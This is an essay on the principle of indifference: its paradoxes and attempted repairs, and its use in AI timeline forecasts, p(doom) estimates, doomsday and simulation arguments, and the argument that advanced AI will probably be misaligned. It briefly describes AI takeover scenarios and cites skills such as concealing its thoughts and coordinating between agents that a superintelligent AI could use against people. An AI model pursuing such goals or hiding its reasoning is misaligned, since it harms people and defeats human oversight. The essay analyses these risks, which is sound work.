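# The principle of indifference in arguments about AI risk

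## The principle of indifference, its paradoxes and the attempts to repair it

The principle of indifference is the rule that every option gets the same probability when nothing favours one over another. Arguments about AI rely on it, often without naming it. Some people see no more reason to expect a good outcome than a bad one, so they give even odds as their p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Others start from all the goals an AI could have, note that few of them suit human beings, and conclude that an advanced AI will probably be misaligned, meaning that its goals will differ from those its developers intended. A related argument is about how many of the neural networks that training might produce would behave well only for strategic reasons. Each argument depends on a choice of what to count, and a different choice can give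 a different answer. Mathematicians have known about this weakness since the nineteenth century, mostly from puzzles unrelated to computers.

### The rule and its history

A partition divides what might happen into options, exactly one of which must occur. If a partition has n options and nothing known favours any of them, each has probability 1/n, and an event that covers k of them has probability k/n. A die has six faces, three of them even, so the probability of rolling an even number is 3/6.

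According to *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the rule, it probably originated with Jacob Bernoulli. In a 1713 book, he held that every ball in an urn is equally likely to come out, because there is no reason why one should come out more readily than another. In 1814, Laplace used the same idea to define probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases, where we are equally uncertain about each case. Johannes von Kries named the rule the principle of insufficient reason in 1886, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921.

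The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that Laplace's definition is circular if being "equally uncertain" about several cases only means giving them equal probability. Keynes instead stated the rule in terms of reasons, so that alternatives are equally probable when there is no known reason to assert one rather than another. He gave the rule its name, but he also criticized it because he thought it led to contradictions as it stood.

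For the die, the rule gives six a probability of 1/6 when applied to the faces, but 1/2 when applied to "six" and "not six", which also exclude each other and cover every case. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science Norton retells one of Keynes's examples, a book whose cover nobody has seen. Applied to "red" and "not red", the rule gives red a probability of 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. These colours exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 3/2.

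Keynes's remedy was to restrict the rule to alternatives that, given what we know, we cannot split further into alternatives of the same form. "Not six" splits into "one", "two" and so on, each of the form "the die shows x", so we cannot count it as a single alternative alongside "six". This is a good restriction, and it works for more than dice. Norton describes a diamond-shaped checkerboard of thirteen squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, with one square secretly chosen. Indifference over the five rows gives the single squares at the top and bottom a probability of 1/5 each. Both are in the central column, so that column must have a probability of at least 2/5. But indifference over the five columns gives it 1/5. Keynes's restriction excludes both rows and columns, since both split into squares, and gives each square 1/13.

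The restriction can't be applied, though, when the options form a continuum, because any interval of lengths can be split into shorter intervals indefinitely. Keynes recognised this and suggested fixing small equal units in advance, but someone must then choose the quantity in which the units are equal.

### Cubes and chords

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of between 0 and 1 foot, and an outsider knows nothing else about its output. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot? If the outsider spreads probability evenly over length, the answer is 1/2. But those same cubes have faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot, out of a possible 1, so an even spread over area gives 1/4. They have volumes of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, also out of a possible 1, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8. The Stanford Encyclopedia adapts this example from the philosopher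 Bas van Fraassen.

A distribution that is uniform over one of these quantities is uneven over the others. If volume is uniform, the density over side length L is 3L², so the outsider is treating large cubes as more likely than small ones. More generally, if the k-th power of the length is uniform, the probability that the length is at most 1/2 is (1/2)^k, which can take any value strictly between 0 and 1 depending on the choice of positive k.

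Richard von Mises gave the example of a mixture that contains between a third and three times as much wine as water. The probability that it contains at most twice as much wine as water is 5/8 if we spread probability evenly over the ratio of wine to water, but 15/16 if we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine.

The most famous of these puzzles comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it at the end of the 1880s. If a chord is drawn at random in a circle, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? (Bertrand asked about shorter chords, and later writers reversed the question.) If the circle has radius R, a chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(R² − d²). The triangle's sides are at distance R/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within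 R/2 of the centre. There are three natural ways to draw a chord "at random".

- **By endpoints.** Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle; the circle looks the same from every point on the rim, so the choice of point does not matter. The chord can leave at any angle from 0° to 180° to the tangent. The two sides of the triangle that meet at that corner cut this range into three angles of 60°, and only chords in the middle one are longer than a side. An even spread over the angle gives 1/3.
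- **By distance along a radius.** Fix the chord's direction instead. It then crosses some radius at right angles, at a distance from the centre of anything from 0 to R, and it is longer than a side if that distance is less than R/2. An even spread over distance gives 1/2.
- **By midpoint.** Pick a point in the disc and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a circle of radius R/2, which has a quarter of the area of the whole. An even spread over area gives 1/4.

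Bertrand's verdict, which Norton quotes, was that none of the three answers is wrong and none correct: the question is badly posed.

One can't find the probabilities by counting chords, because there are infinitely many. Each chord gets probability zero, and adding zeros doesn't settle how likely a whole range of chords is. One first needs a measure, which gives each set in a suitable family of sets a size of zero or more, so that the sizes of sets that do not overlap add up. Length is a measure on the points of a line, and area is a measure on the points of a disc. Given a measure, the principle of indifference assigns equal probability to sets of equal size, and the probability of a set is its size divided by the size of the whole.

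Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the set of chords has no natural measure. Each of Bertrand's methods pairs the chords with things that do have one (angles, distances, points in a disc) and uses their measure for the chords. There are infinitely many such pairings, so one could probably get any answer between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable measure.

Shackel does think the midpoint method can be ruled out, because it sends every diameter to a single point, the centre, and so gives the whole set of diameters probability zero. This seems too quick, because the same objection applies to the other two methods, which also give that set probability zero. On the radius method a diameter is a chord at distance exactly zero from the centre, and on the endpoint method the angle has to be exactly 90°.

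### Attempts at repair

Louis Marinoff suggested in 1994 that Bertrand had asked several questions at once, and that indifference gives one consistent answer for each procedure that might produce the chord. Shackel, drawing on van Fraassen, replies that the principle was supposed to help people who do not know the procedure, and that they no longer need it once somebody tells them which quantity is uniform. One could also apply indifference to the procedures themselves. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, but this doesn't explain why we should choose those three procedures out of infinitely many. Averaging over all of them would require a measure on the space of measures, and choosing that measure raises the same problem again.

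The physicist Jaynes (1973) argued instead, in *The Well-Posed Problem*, that Bertrand had asked a single question, and that what the question leaves out is enough to answer it. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when we shrink the circle or shift it slightly. Jaynes called for indifference between problems we cannot tell apart, rather than between events.

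The derivation is short. Picture long straws falling across the circle, and let f(r) be the probability density, per unit of area, for the chord's midpoint at distance r from the centre. (Turning the circle must make no difference either, so only the distance matters.) If a smaller circle with the same centre has to pose the same problem, then f must have the form

f(r) = q·r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

for some positive number q. The endpoint method does not fit this form, so 1/3 drops out. The radius method is q = 1 and the midpoint method is q = 2. The probability of a longer chord comes to (1/2)^q, which is the cube factory's formula over again, with q where the power of the length used to be. Now shift the circle sideways. A straw that crosses both the old circle and the new one has a midpoint in each, and the matching regions must get equal probability, because they describe the same straws. Only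 q = 1 achieves that, and the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tested the prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle on the floor. The lengths of the chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction. Jaynes explained that any other result would require skill, because a thrower who cannot be sure of hitting the circle can hardly produce one pattern of chords on this circle and a different pattern on a circle an inch away.

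Shackel objects that this solves a different problem. Bertrand asked about a chord in a circle, but Jaynes's argument needs lines that extend past the circle and cut other circles too, so that a chord of one circle corresponds to a chord of another. That is natural for straws, but nothing in Bertrand's question requires it. Drory (2015) goes further and derives each of the three classical answers from the same symmetries Jaynes used (rotation, scaling and shifting) by changing the process imagined to produce the chords. The symmetries therefore don't determine an answer until someone specifies the process. The straw experiment is good evidence about clumsily thrown straws, but someone who spun a well-balanced pointer fixed to the rim would find 1/3. Jaynes conceded that his method doesn't work in every case. He gave the example of wine and water, where so much is left open that no answer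 holds under all the changes one could make.

Jaynes championed a second generalisation, the principle of maximum entropy, under which one chooses, from all the probability assignments that fit what one knows, the one with the greatest entropy. The entropy of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger the more evenly the probabilities are spread. For two options at 1/2 each it is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms); at 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 0.33. If one knows only that there are n options, entropy is greatest when each has probability 1/n, which is the same assignment the principle of indifference gives. Maximum entropy can also use partial knowledge. If one knows that a die averages 4.5 instead of 3.5, for example, it gives definite unequal probabilities that favour the high faces.

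Maximum entropy still depends on the partition. Given only the options "six" and "not six", it assigns each a probability of 1/2. For a continuous quantity, the obvious formula, −∫ p log p, gives different results for different variables, so the answer for the cube factory is 1/2 in terms of length and 1/8 in terms of volume. The usual repair is to use −∫ p log(p/m), where m is a reference measure chosen beforehand. The answer then no longer depends on the variable. But without further information, the density with the greatest entropy is proportional to m, so the choice of m determines the answer.

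People still defend the principle of indifference despite its paradoxes, largely because Bayesians need a starting point for learning. Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, so they need a prior, the probabilities they hold before taking the relevant evidence into account. Subjective Bayesians allow a great many priors. Objective Bayesians think that reason narrows the choice further, and the principle of indifference is the best-known way to narrow it.

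Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes that objective Bayesians choose the partition by applying indifference to whatever explains the rest. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue and green ones, and leaves a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Indifference over the lamp's states gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while indifference over the marble's colors gives 1/3. The marble's color explains the lamp's state, so Huemer says 1/3, which is surely what most people would say. In another example, an artificial brain is in one of four million physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Indifference between pain, pleasure and neither gives pain a probability of 1/3. Huemer applies indifference to the physical states instead, since they determine the feelings, and gets 0.025.

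The rule also yields an answer in cases that look like the cube factory. Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. The probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if one spreads probability over the time, and 2/3 if one spreads it over the speed. Speed causes duration, Huemer argues, so 2/3 is right. (A driver with an appointment picks the speed to suit the arrival time, however, and then it is less clear what explains what.)

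Huemer's main aim is to justify induction. Suppose an unknown process produces A or B each time, and has produced A on all of the first i occasions. If every possible sequence of results started out equally probable, the next result is A with probability 1/2 however long the run, so we can't learn from past results. Huemer replies that the process has some fixed chance c of producing A, and that this chance explains the sequence. If we spread probability evenly over c, the probability of getting A i times in a row is ∫₀¹cⁱdc = 1/(i+1). The probability that the next result is also A is then (i+1)/(i+2), which is 99% after 98 As in a row.

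Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* raises several difficulties. The plainest is that it is not obvious how Huemer's rule applies to the cube factory. One would have to know whether the machine cuts to a length or pours out a volume, and an outsider who knew that would hardly need the rule. A worse difficulty is that rival partitions can sit at the same level of explanation. Huemer gives 1/3 each to the views that natural laws are deterministic, that they are probabilistic, and that they merely summarise what happens (the "Humean" view, after David Hume). But one could equally divide the views into Humean and non-Humean first, which gives the Humean view 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Explanation was supposed to decide between partitions, but here it leaves the same ambiguity as "six or not six". Smithson also asks why the chance of A should stay fixed. If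 one spreads probability over every way the chance could vary with time, the probability that the next outcome is A returns to 1/2.

Sometimes neither of two quantities explains the other, and Huemer allows that the probability may then have no definite value. People may also not know the most basic level of explanation, so they have to work from the most basic level they know and revise when they discover a more basic one. That is a sensible concession, but it makes the prior depend on how far science has progressed.

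### Symmetry or ignorance

Hardly anyone objects to the rule when the options are finite in number and alike in a way everybody recognises. If a prize is behind one of three doors, the chance of picking the right one is 1/3, and nobody worries that describing the doors differently would change this. Jaynes notes that people bet real money on the probabilities of poker hands, which rest on treating every arrangement of a well-shuffled pack as equally likely.

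People dispute why it works there. Norton answers that we know a good deal about dice. Their makers take care that they are cubes, players roll them vigorously, and the physics is the same for each face. The principle of indifference relies only on having "no reason to favour one over the other", even where there may be no such physics. Keynes made a related point about urns. If somebody draws the balls with a magnet, and the black ones are iron and the white ones tin, colour matters very much. Anyone who calls black and white equally likely must already have judged that the drawing works in a way that makes the differences between them irrelevant.

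Physics offers some support for this side. When two particles are placed in two boxes, the probability that both are in the left-hand box depends on how the arrangements are counted. If the particles are treated as distinguishable, there are four arrangements, and weighting them equally gives a probability of 1/4. If swapping the particles doesn't make a new arrangement, there are three, and the probability is 1/3. If the particles also can't share a box, there is one, and the probability is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second count, electrons follow the third, and no known particles follow the first. Nobody could have worked that out from ignorance. Jaynes would point to James Clerk Maxwell, who predicted the viscosity of gases from a judgment about equally possible cases, without any data on how molecules were moving. That success is impressive,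 but experiments had to confirm the prediction, and a different count would have given a different one.

Defenders of the ignorance reading reply that giving one option more than an equal share of the probability means acting as if one knew something in its favour, so someone who knows nothing has to divide it equally. Critics answer that this derives information from ignorance, and that someone who knows nothing should hold a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, or assign no probability at all.

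Norton is in the last camp and argues from an example with two coins. If they have been tossed fairly and separately, the four results (two heads, two tails, and one of each in either order) each have probability 1/4. Now suppose that the coins are lying on a table and nobody knows how they got there. They might belong to a collector, who would probably want to show both sides. Norton argues that in complete ignorance, "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" deserve the same degree of support, call it I, and so does "one of each", which combines the two. If this degree of support were a probability, then I = 2I, so I = 0, and the probabilities of the four results could not add up to 1.

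## Equal odds for outcomes and observers: forecasts of AGI, catastrophe and extinction

If Norton is right, people who know nothing have no probability to report. Most people who make forecasts about AI want a number anyway, and one way to get one is the rule of succession, the calculation from Huemer's defence of induction. It goes back to Laplace, who used it to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters can also use it to estimate how soon something will happen for the first time.

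### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021) tried the rule on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and spread probability evenly over p from 0 to 1. As with Huemer's run of As, the probability of n failures in a row is then 1/(n+1), and the probability of n+m failures in a row is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next m trials all fail, given that the first n did: (n+1)/(n+m+1). So at least one of the next m succeeds with probability

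m/(n+m+1),

which for a single trial is 1/(n+2).

Historians usually date the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. That makes 70 failures by 2026, and the probability of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But one could also start counting in 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest and the current approach began to spread. Then there are 14 failures, and the probability is 10/25, or 40%. Starting in 1800, with the industrial revolution, gives 10/237, or about 4%. The rule doesn't specify which start date to use.

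It also gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success, whether a trial lasts a day or a century. A forecaster in 1956 who counted in years would have put the chance of AGI within a decade at 10/11, or 91%. Counting in two-year periods gives 83%, and counting in months gives 99%. The choice of trial length matters less after a long run of failures, and switching from years to months now moves the ten-year forecast only from 12.3% to 12.5%. But as Davidson points out, a prior that was far too optimistic at the start is still too optimistic after updating on the failures.

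Davidson instead lets the forecaster choose the starting point. If the probability that the first trial succeeds is 1/N, then after n failures the probability for the next trial is 1/(N + n/v), where a smaller v makes the probability fall faster. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1. Davidson preferred to keep v at about 1 but set the first-trial probability for a year of research between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He based this range on comparable efforts, including eleven ambitious scientific and technological projects with a median completion time of 75 years. He called these arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

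With v = 1, the probability of success in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). For the sixteen years from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, this gave 16/379, or 4%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Davidson then redefined a trial as a percentage increase in either the total number of researcher-years or the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so more trials would fit into the same sixteen years, and his central estimate rose to 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. He then averaged over the different versions, with weights he set by intuition, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036.

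This is a large improvement on Laplace, but it relies little on indifference, because the answer depends mostly on 1/300, which is a judgment about what AGI resembles. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" of AGI isn't a clear enough event to have a sensible probability.

Davidson also deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near it. By 2026 the omission makes them too low. Carried forward to 2026, his central calendar-year version gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, for AGI in the next ten years. Its probability for any single year has fallen slightly every year since 2021, even though AI systems have improved enormously. People who look at the systems give very different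 forecasts. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, from August 2026, Irving, the chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, expects that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within two to three years. The largest uncertainty in that forecast is whether models will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgment. Researchers can gather evidence on that question, but a method that only counts years without AGI doesn't use it.

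### Fifty-fifty

For p(doom) there isn't even a run of failures to count. With two outcomes, doom and no doom, the principle of indifference gives 1/2 to each. With four (everyone dies, AI takes control but people survive, people keep control and little changes, people keep control and prosper), it gives 1/4 to each, so the probability of doom, if doom means extinction, falls from 1/2 to 1/4. It rises to 2/3 if the three outcomes are doom from people misusing AI, doom from AI escaping control, and neither.

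Equal odds also cause trouble when forecasts have dates. Someone who claims to be totally ignorant might give a probability of 1/2 to both "AI kills everyone by 2050" and "AI kills everyone by 2100". But the first implies the second, so the probability that AI kills everyone in the fifty years between those dates would have to be zero.

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, is the best-known defence of 50% as the probability to assign under total ignorance. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that we should therefore go ahead. Alexander replied with the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or in need of uranium. If the danger were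 1% because they kill everybody in only one of a hundred listed possibilities, anyone could halve it by thinking of another hundred harmless ones. Counting scenarios only works if they are equally specific and equally likely, and nobody has checked that they are.

So far this is a good argument against indifference. But Alexander then says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. He argues that anyone who gives a different number is relying on something other than uncertainty and has to make a specific case. But "greeblic" could be a colour. If bloxors could instead be either of two other equally mysterious colours, each of the three gets 50% and the probabilities add up to 3/2, as with Keynes's book. The 50% seems right for bloxors only because we know too little even to list the alternatives. We are never quite that ignorant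 about AI, and Alexander doesn't reason as if we were. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question a lot.

It is hard to find a clear case of a prominent person saying 50% because they have no idea. The nearest is probably Irving (2026), who believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving does not claim the figure is precise and stresses that several of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. But the essay also gives reasons for worry. It names four skills that would be enough for a superintelligent AI to kill everyone (hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and coordination between agents), and Irving thinks they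 are very close to what companies already train for. Someone with reasons on both sides can reach 50% without using the principle of indifference.

Other candidates fit less well. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several of them. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said in 2024 that the outcome was "a coin toss", but he gave a reason, adding "especially given the approach we are taking right now". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, did appeal to ignorance when asked in 2011 about extinction soon after human-level AI. He said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and that nobody had a good estimate, but the midpoint of that range is well below a half. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said "50-50" in an interview in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024),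 but he was talking about whether AI will become more intelligent than people within twenty years. According to Nolan, in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton has said that the probability of AI taking over is very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that 10% to 20% is a "wild guess".

People outside the field may not hear such figures as guesses. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while most other people compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane. The two readings call for different responses, and listeners can't tell from the number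 alone which one the speaker meant.

### Declining to give a number

One response is to stop giving single numbers and treat AI risk as a case of Knightian uncertainty. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where one can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot. On this view, the evidence about AI doesn't justify any particular p(doom), and neither 50% nor 5% is the right way to express that uncertainty.

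A less drastic version keeps probabilities but uses a set of them instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the alternatives to standard probability theory. Someone who refuses to choose within Davidson's preferred range of first-trial probabilities would say that the chance of AGI in the next ten years, by the calendar-year method, is between 0.9% and 5.6%. But somebody still has to choose the set. If it contains every possible prior, then for any amount of evidence it will contain some priors which that evidence barely moves, so the range never narrows.

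Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers instead of one. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three unseen sides. One side in six is known to have a star, so "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers represents ignorance. Lohn suggests 1/3 as a reasonable probability, because one of the three visible sides has a star. But if each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not, the probability is 5/12, so even this simple example has no single neutral answer.

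The method can distinguish between experts who give the same p(doom). Suppose two experts both say 25%. One thinks the evidence is complete and supports a 25% chance of catastrophe. The other has a tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe, three times as much against it, and almost total ignorance about the rest. The second expert's Plausibility is 99.7%, and a government might well want to know that. Combining experts' views is harder. If two experts are 15% and 20% sure of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they are instead sure of safety for the rest, one standard rule gives a Belief of 4.2%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that asking for Belief and Plausibility still means trying to quantify the unknowable.

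In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object in particular to governments using such numbers. They see three ways forecasters could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use records of similar events, as insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids from the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median expert forecaster gave 0.38%.

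Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters' track records are almost no help in choosing whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. On one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of such figures, and should prefer policies that do well across a range of estimates. This seems right about the figures, but it doesn't settle what to do. They also hold that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but as one reader of the essay remarked, uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions increase it. Alexander makes a similar point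 about estimating the risk from past events. No major invention since agriculture has killed everybody, which suggests a risk of about 0%, but when more intelligent species of human ancestors appeared, they repeatedly replaced the earlier ones, which suggests about 100%.

Defenders of single probabilities reply with a bet. You are watching from another world, where nothing that happens here can hurt you. You will get a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone, and you will pay one cent if it does. They argue that refusing would be absurd, and that accepting means treating survival as more likely than about one in a hundred billion. They conclude that you had a probability all along, and that changing the stakes could reveal it.

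Changing the stakes may not lead to one number. Suppose a ticket pays $1 in case of catastrophe. Somebody might buy it for anything under 10 cents, sell it for anything over 60 cents, and do neither in between. That person accepts the billion-dollar bet and still has no single p(doom), only a range from 10% to 60%. Such caution can make them miss a sure profit. If they were offered the catastrophe ticket for 45 cents, and later a ticket on survival for 45 cents, they would turn down each one, although the pair costs 90 cents and is certain to pay $1. They can avoid this by considering the two offers together, but then they need a rule for making decisions with a range, and there are several. Governments can't always decline to bet, since allowing AI development and stopping it are both choices, but a choice shows only which side of some threshold a government's estimate falls on. Even if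 the betting argument succeeded completely, it would show that everyone has some p(doom), not that an ignorant person's should be 1/2.

### Which observer are you?

The doomsday argument applies indifference to people instead of outcomes. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed it in 1983, the philosopher John Leslie championed it, and J. Richard Gott arrived at it independently. If all the humans who will ever live are numbered in order of birth, and you are equally likely to be any of them, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%. In that case, your birth rank n is more than N/20, where N is the total, so N is less than 20n. About 120 billion people have been born so far, which puts the limit at 2.4 trillion. At today's rate of some 130 million births a year, humanity would reach it in around 17,000 years. That is a long way off, but such a limit would rule out most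 hopes of a long future in space.

Gott's argument is closely related to Laplace's rule. If we apply Laplace's rule to shorter and shorter trials, the chance of AGI within m more years, after n years without it, approaches m/(n+m). Gott's argument gives the same formula for someone who arrives at a random moment between the start of AI research and AGI. The formula implies a 95% chance that the whole wait will be less than twenty times as long as the wait so far.

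If everybody who ever lives predicted that the total number of people would be less than twenty times their own birth rank, about 95% of them would be right, however large the total turned out to be. But this is a fact about everybody taken together. Indifference over ranks is not enough to get a probability for the total, N, from one person's rank, n, because that also requires a prior for N. If the prior probability of each total is proportional to 1/N, the chance that N is below 20n is 95%. If instead every total from n up to a million times n is equally probable beforehand, the chance is only about 22% (ln 20 divided by ln 1,000,000).

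Another objection is that it's unclear which reference class to use, meaning the group from which you count as a random member. It could include earlier human species, or conscious machines if there are ever any. If it includes only people born since AI research began in 1956, the total so far is roughly 9 billion, and the 17,000 years shrink to about 1,300. The choice of reference class also affects AI forecasts. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the online post that introduced Davidson's work, proposed counting only people who are interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AGI appears, half of all such people live within the last doubling, so someone asking the question today should expect AGI within about one doubling time. Counting years instead of people gives an even chance of waiting another seventy years. Choosing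 between people and years is the same problem as choosing between volume and length in the cube factory, and birth ranks don't help solve it.

Some philosophers also reject the step from "I exist" to "I am a random member of a fixed group". If a world with more people offers more chances to be born, your existence is evidence that the total number of people is large. Weighting each possible total by its size exactly cancels the doomsday argument's shift towards small totals. But it also has the odd consequence that we should strongly favour any theory with a vast number of observers before looking at any other evidence.

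The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, also concerns which observer you are. Suppose that technologically mature civilisations could run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and that the simulated people would be conscious. If there are s simulated histories for every real one, each with about as many people, then the fraction of people who are simulated is s/(s+1). If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations and the rest run none, s is 1,000 and the fraction is 99.9%. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none of those that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in a simulation.

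Bostrom applies a "bland indifference principle" to your own situation. If you know that a fraction x of all observers with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing else you know bears on whether you are one of them, your probability of being simulated should be x. He compares this to a harmless stretch of DNA that a known share of the population carries. Unless you have been tested or have other relevant information, your probability of carrying it is that share.

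Bostrom's bland principle of indifference is much easier to accept than the doomsday argument. It applies a known fraction to one person, whereas the doomsday argument uses one person's position to estimate an unknown total. The doomsday argument also requires you to treat yourself as a random draw from all of history, even though you know you were not born in ancient Egypt or in the year 9000. Bostrom's principle applies only where such knowledge is missing. It still needs a reference class, because someone has to decide which experiences are enough like ours, but there is at least a reason for choosing "people who can't tell from the inside whether they are simulated".

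Estimating x is the hard part. Estimates of how many simulations a civilisation could run rely on what we have learned about physics and computers by observing this world. Anyone who concludes that this world is probably a simulation has to ask whether the computers running it obey the same physics.

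## Equal weight for every possible goal: the space of minds and the power-seeking theorems

The simulation argument counts people who would all exist if its assumptions are right. One of the best-known arguments for expecting advanced AI to be misaligned counts goals instead, and nearly all of them are goals that no mind will ever have. It goes roughly like this:

1. The minds that could exist vary enormously, and human minds are a small cluster among them.
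2. High intelligence can go with almost any goal.
3. Only a tiny part of all possible goals would be good for human beings if a powerful AI pursued them.
4. Without a strong reason to expect some goals rather than others, we should treat an AI's goals as a random draw from all of them.
5. So a superintelligent AI will probably have goals that are bad for us.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but in that space they are close neighbours with nearly identical brains. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it evolved. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a similar map in 2008, with humans in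 a tiny circle, all biological life in a slightly larger one, and other possible minds everywhere else. He used it to warn people against assuming that an AI would resemble them. The variety of possible minds is a good reason to be unsure what an AI will want, but the argument above ends with a confident prediction.

### Possible and probable

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill doesn't seem to determine the ends. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may soon reduce its own intelligence.

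The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. A loaded die can land on any of its six faces, even if it shows a six 99 times out of 100. Likewise, superintelligence might be compatible with every goal even if the methods people use to build AI nearly always produce one of a few. Bostrom himself lists ways to predict a superintelligence's goals. Its designers may know how to give it the goal they want, or they may copy a human brain, in which case it might inherit human motives. He also says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. That claim is less obvious now that developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing. But whether or not it is right, it is a reason to expect some goals more than others, so it isn't an appeal to indifference.

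To get a probability from the thesis, we need a measure on goals, and there is no obvious one, just as there was none for Bertrand's chords. Even the friendly goals are infinite in number, since we can turn one into another by adding a faint preference for a particular number of teacups. We could write each goal as a string of bits and halve its weight for every extra bit. If a friendly goal takes 1,000 more bits to write than "make paperclips", it gets 2^1000 times less weight. But length depends on the language, and the friendly goal could be the shorter of the two in a language with a very short word for "whatever is good for human beings".

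Defenders of the argument reply that the choice of measure hardly matters, since friendly goals are rare under almost all measures. A measure that made them common would have to include a lot of specific information about human beings. Critics answer that "almost all measures" depends on how the measures are weighted, which leads to the same regress as averaging over every way of drawing a chord.

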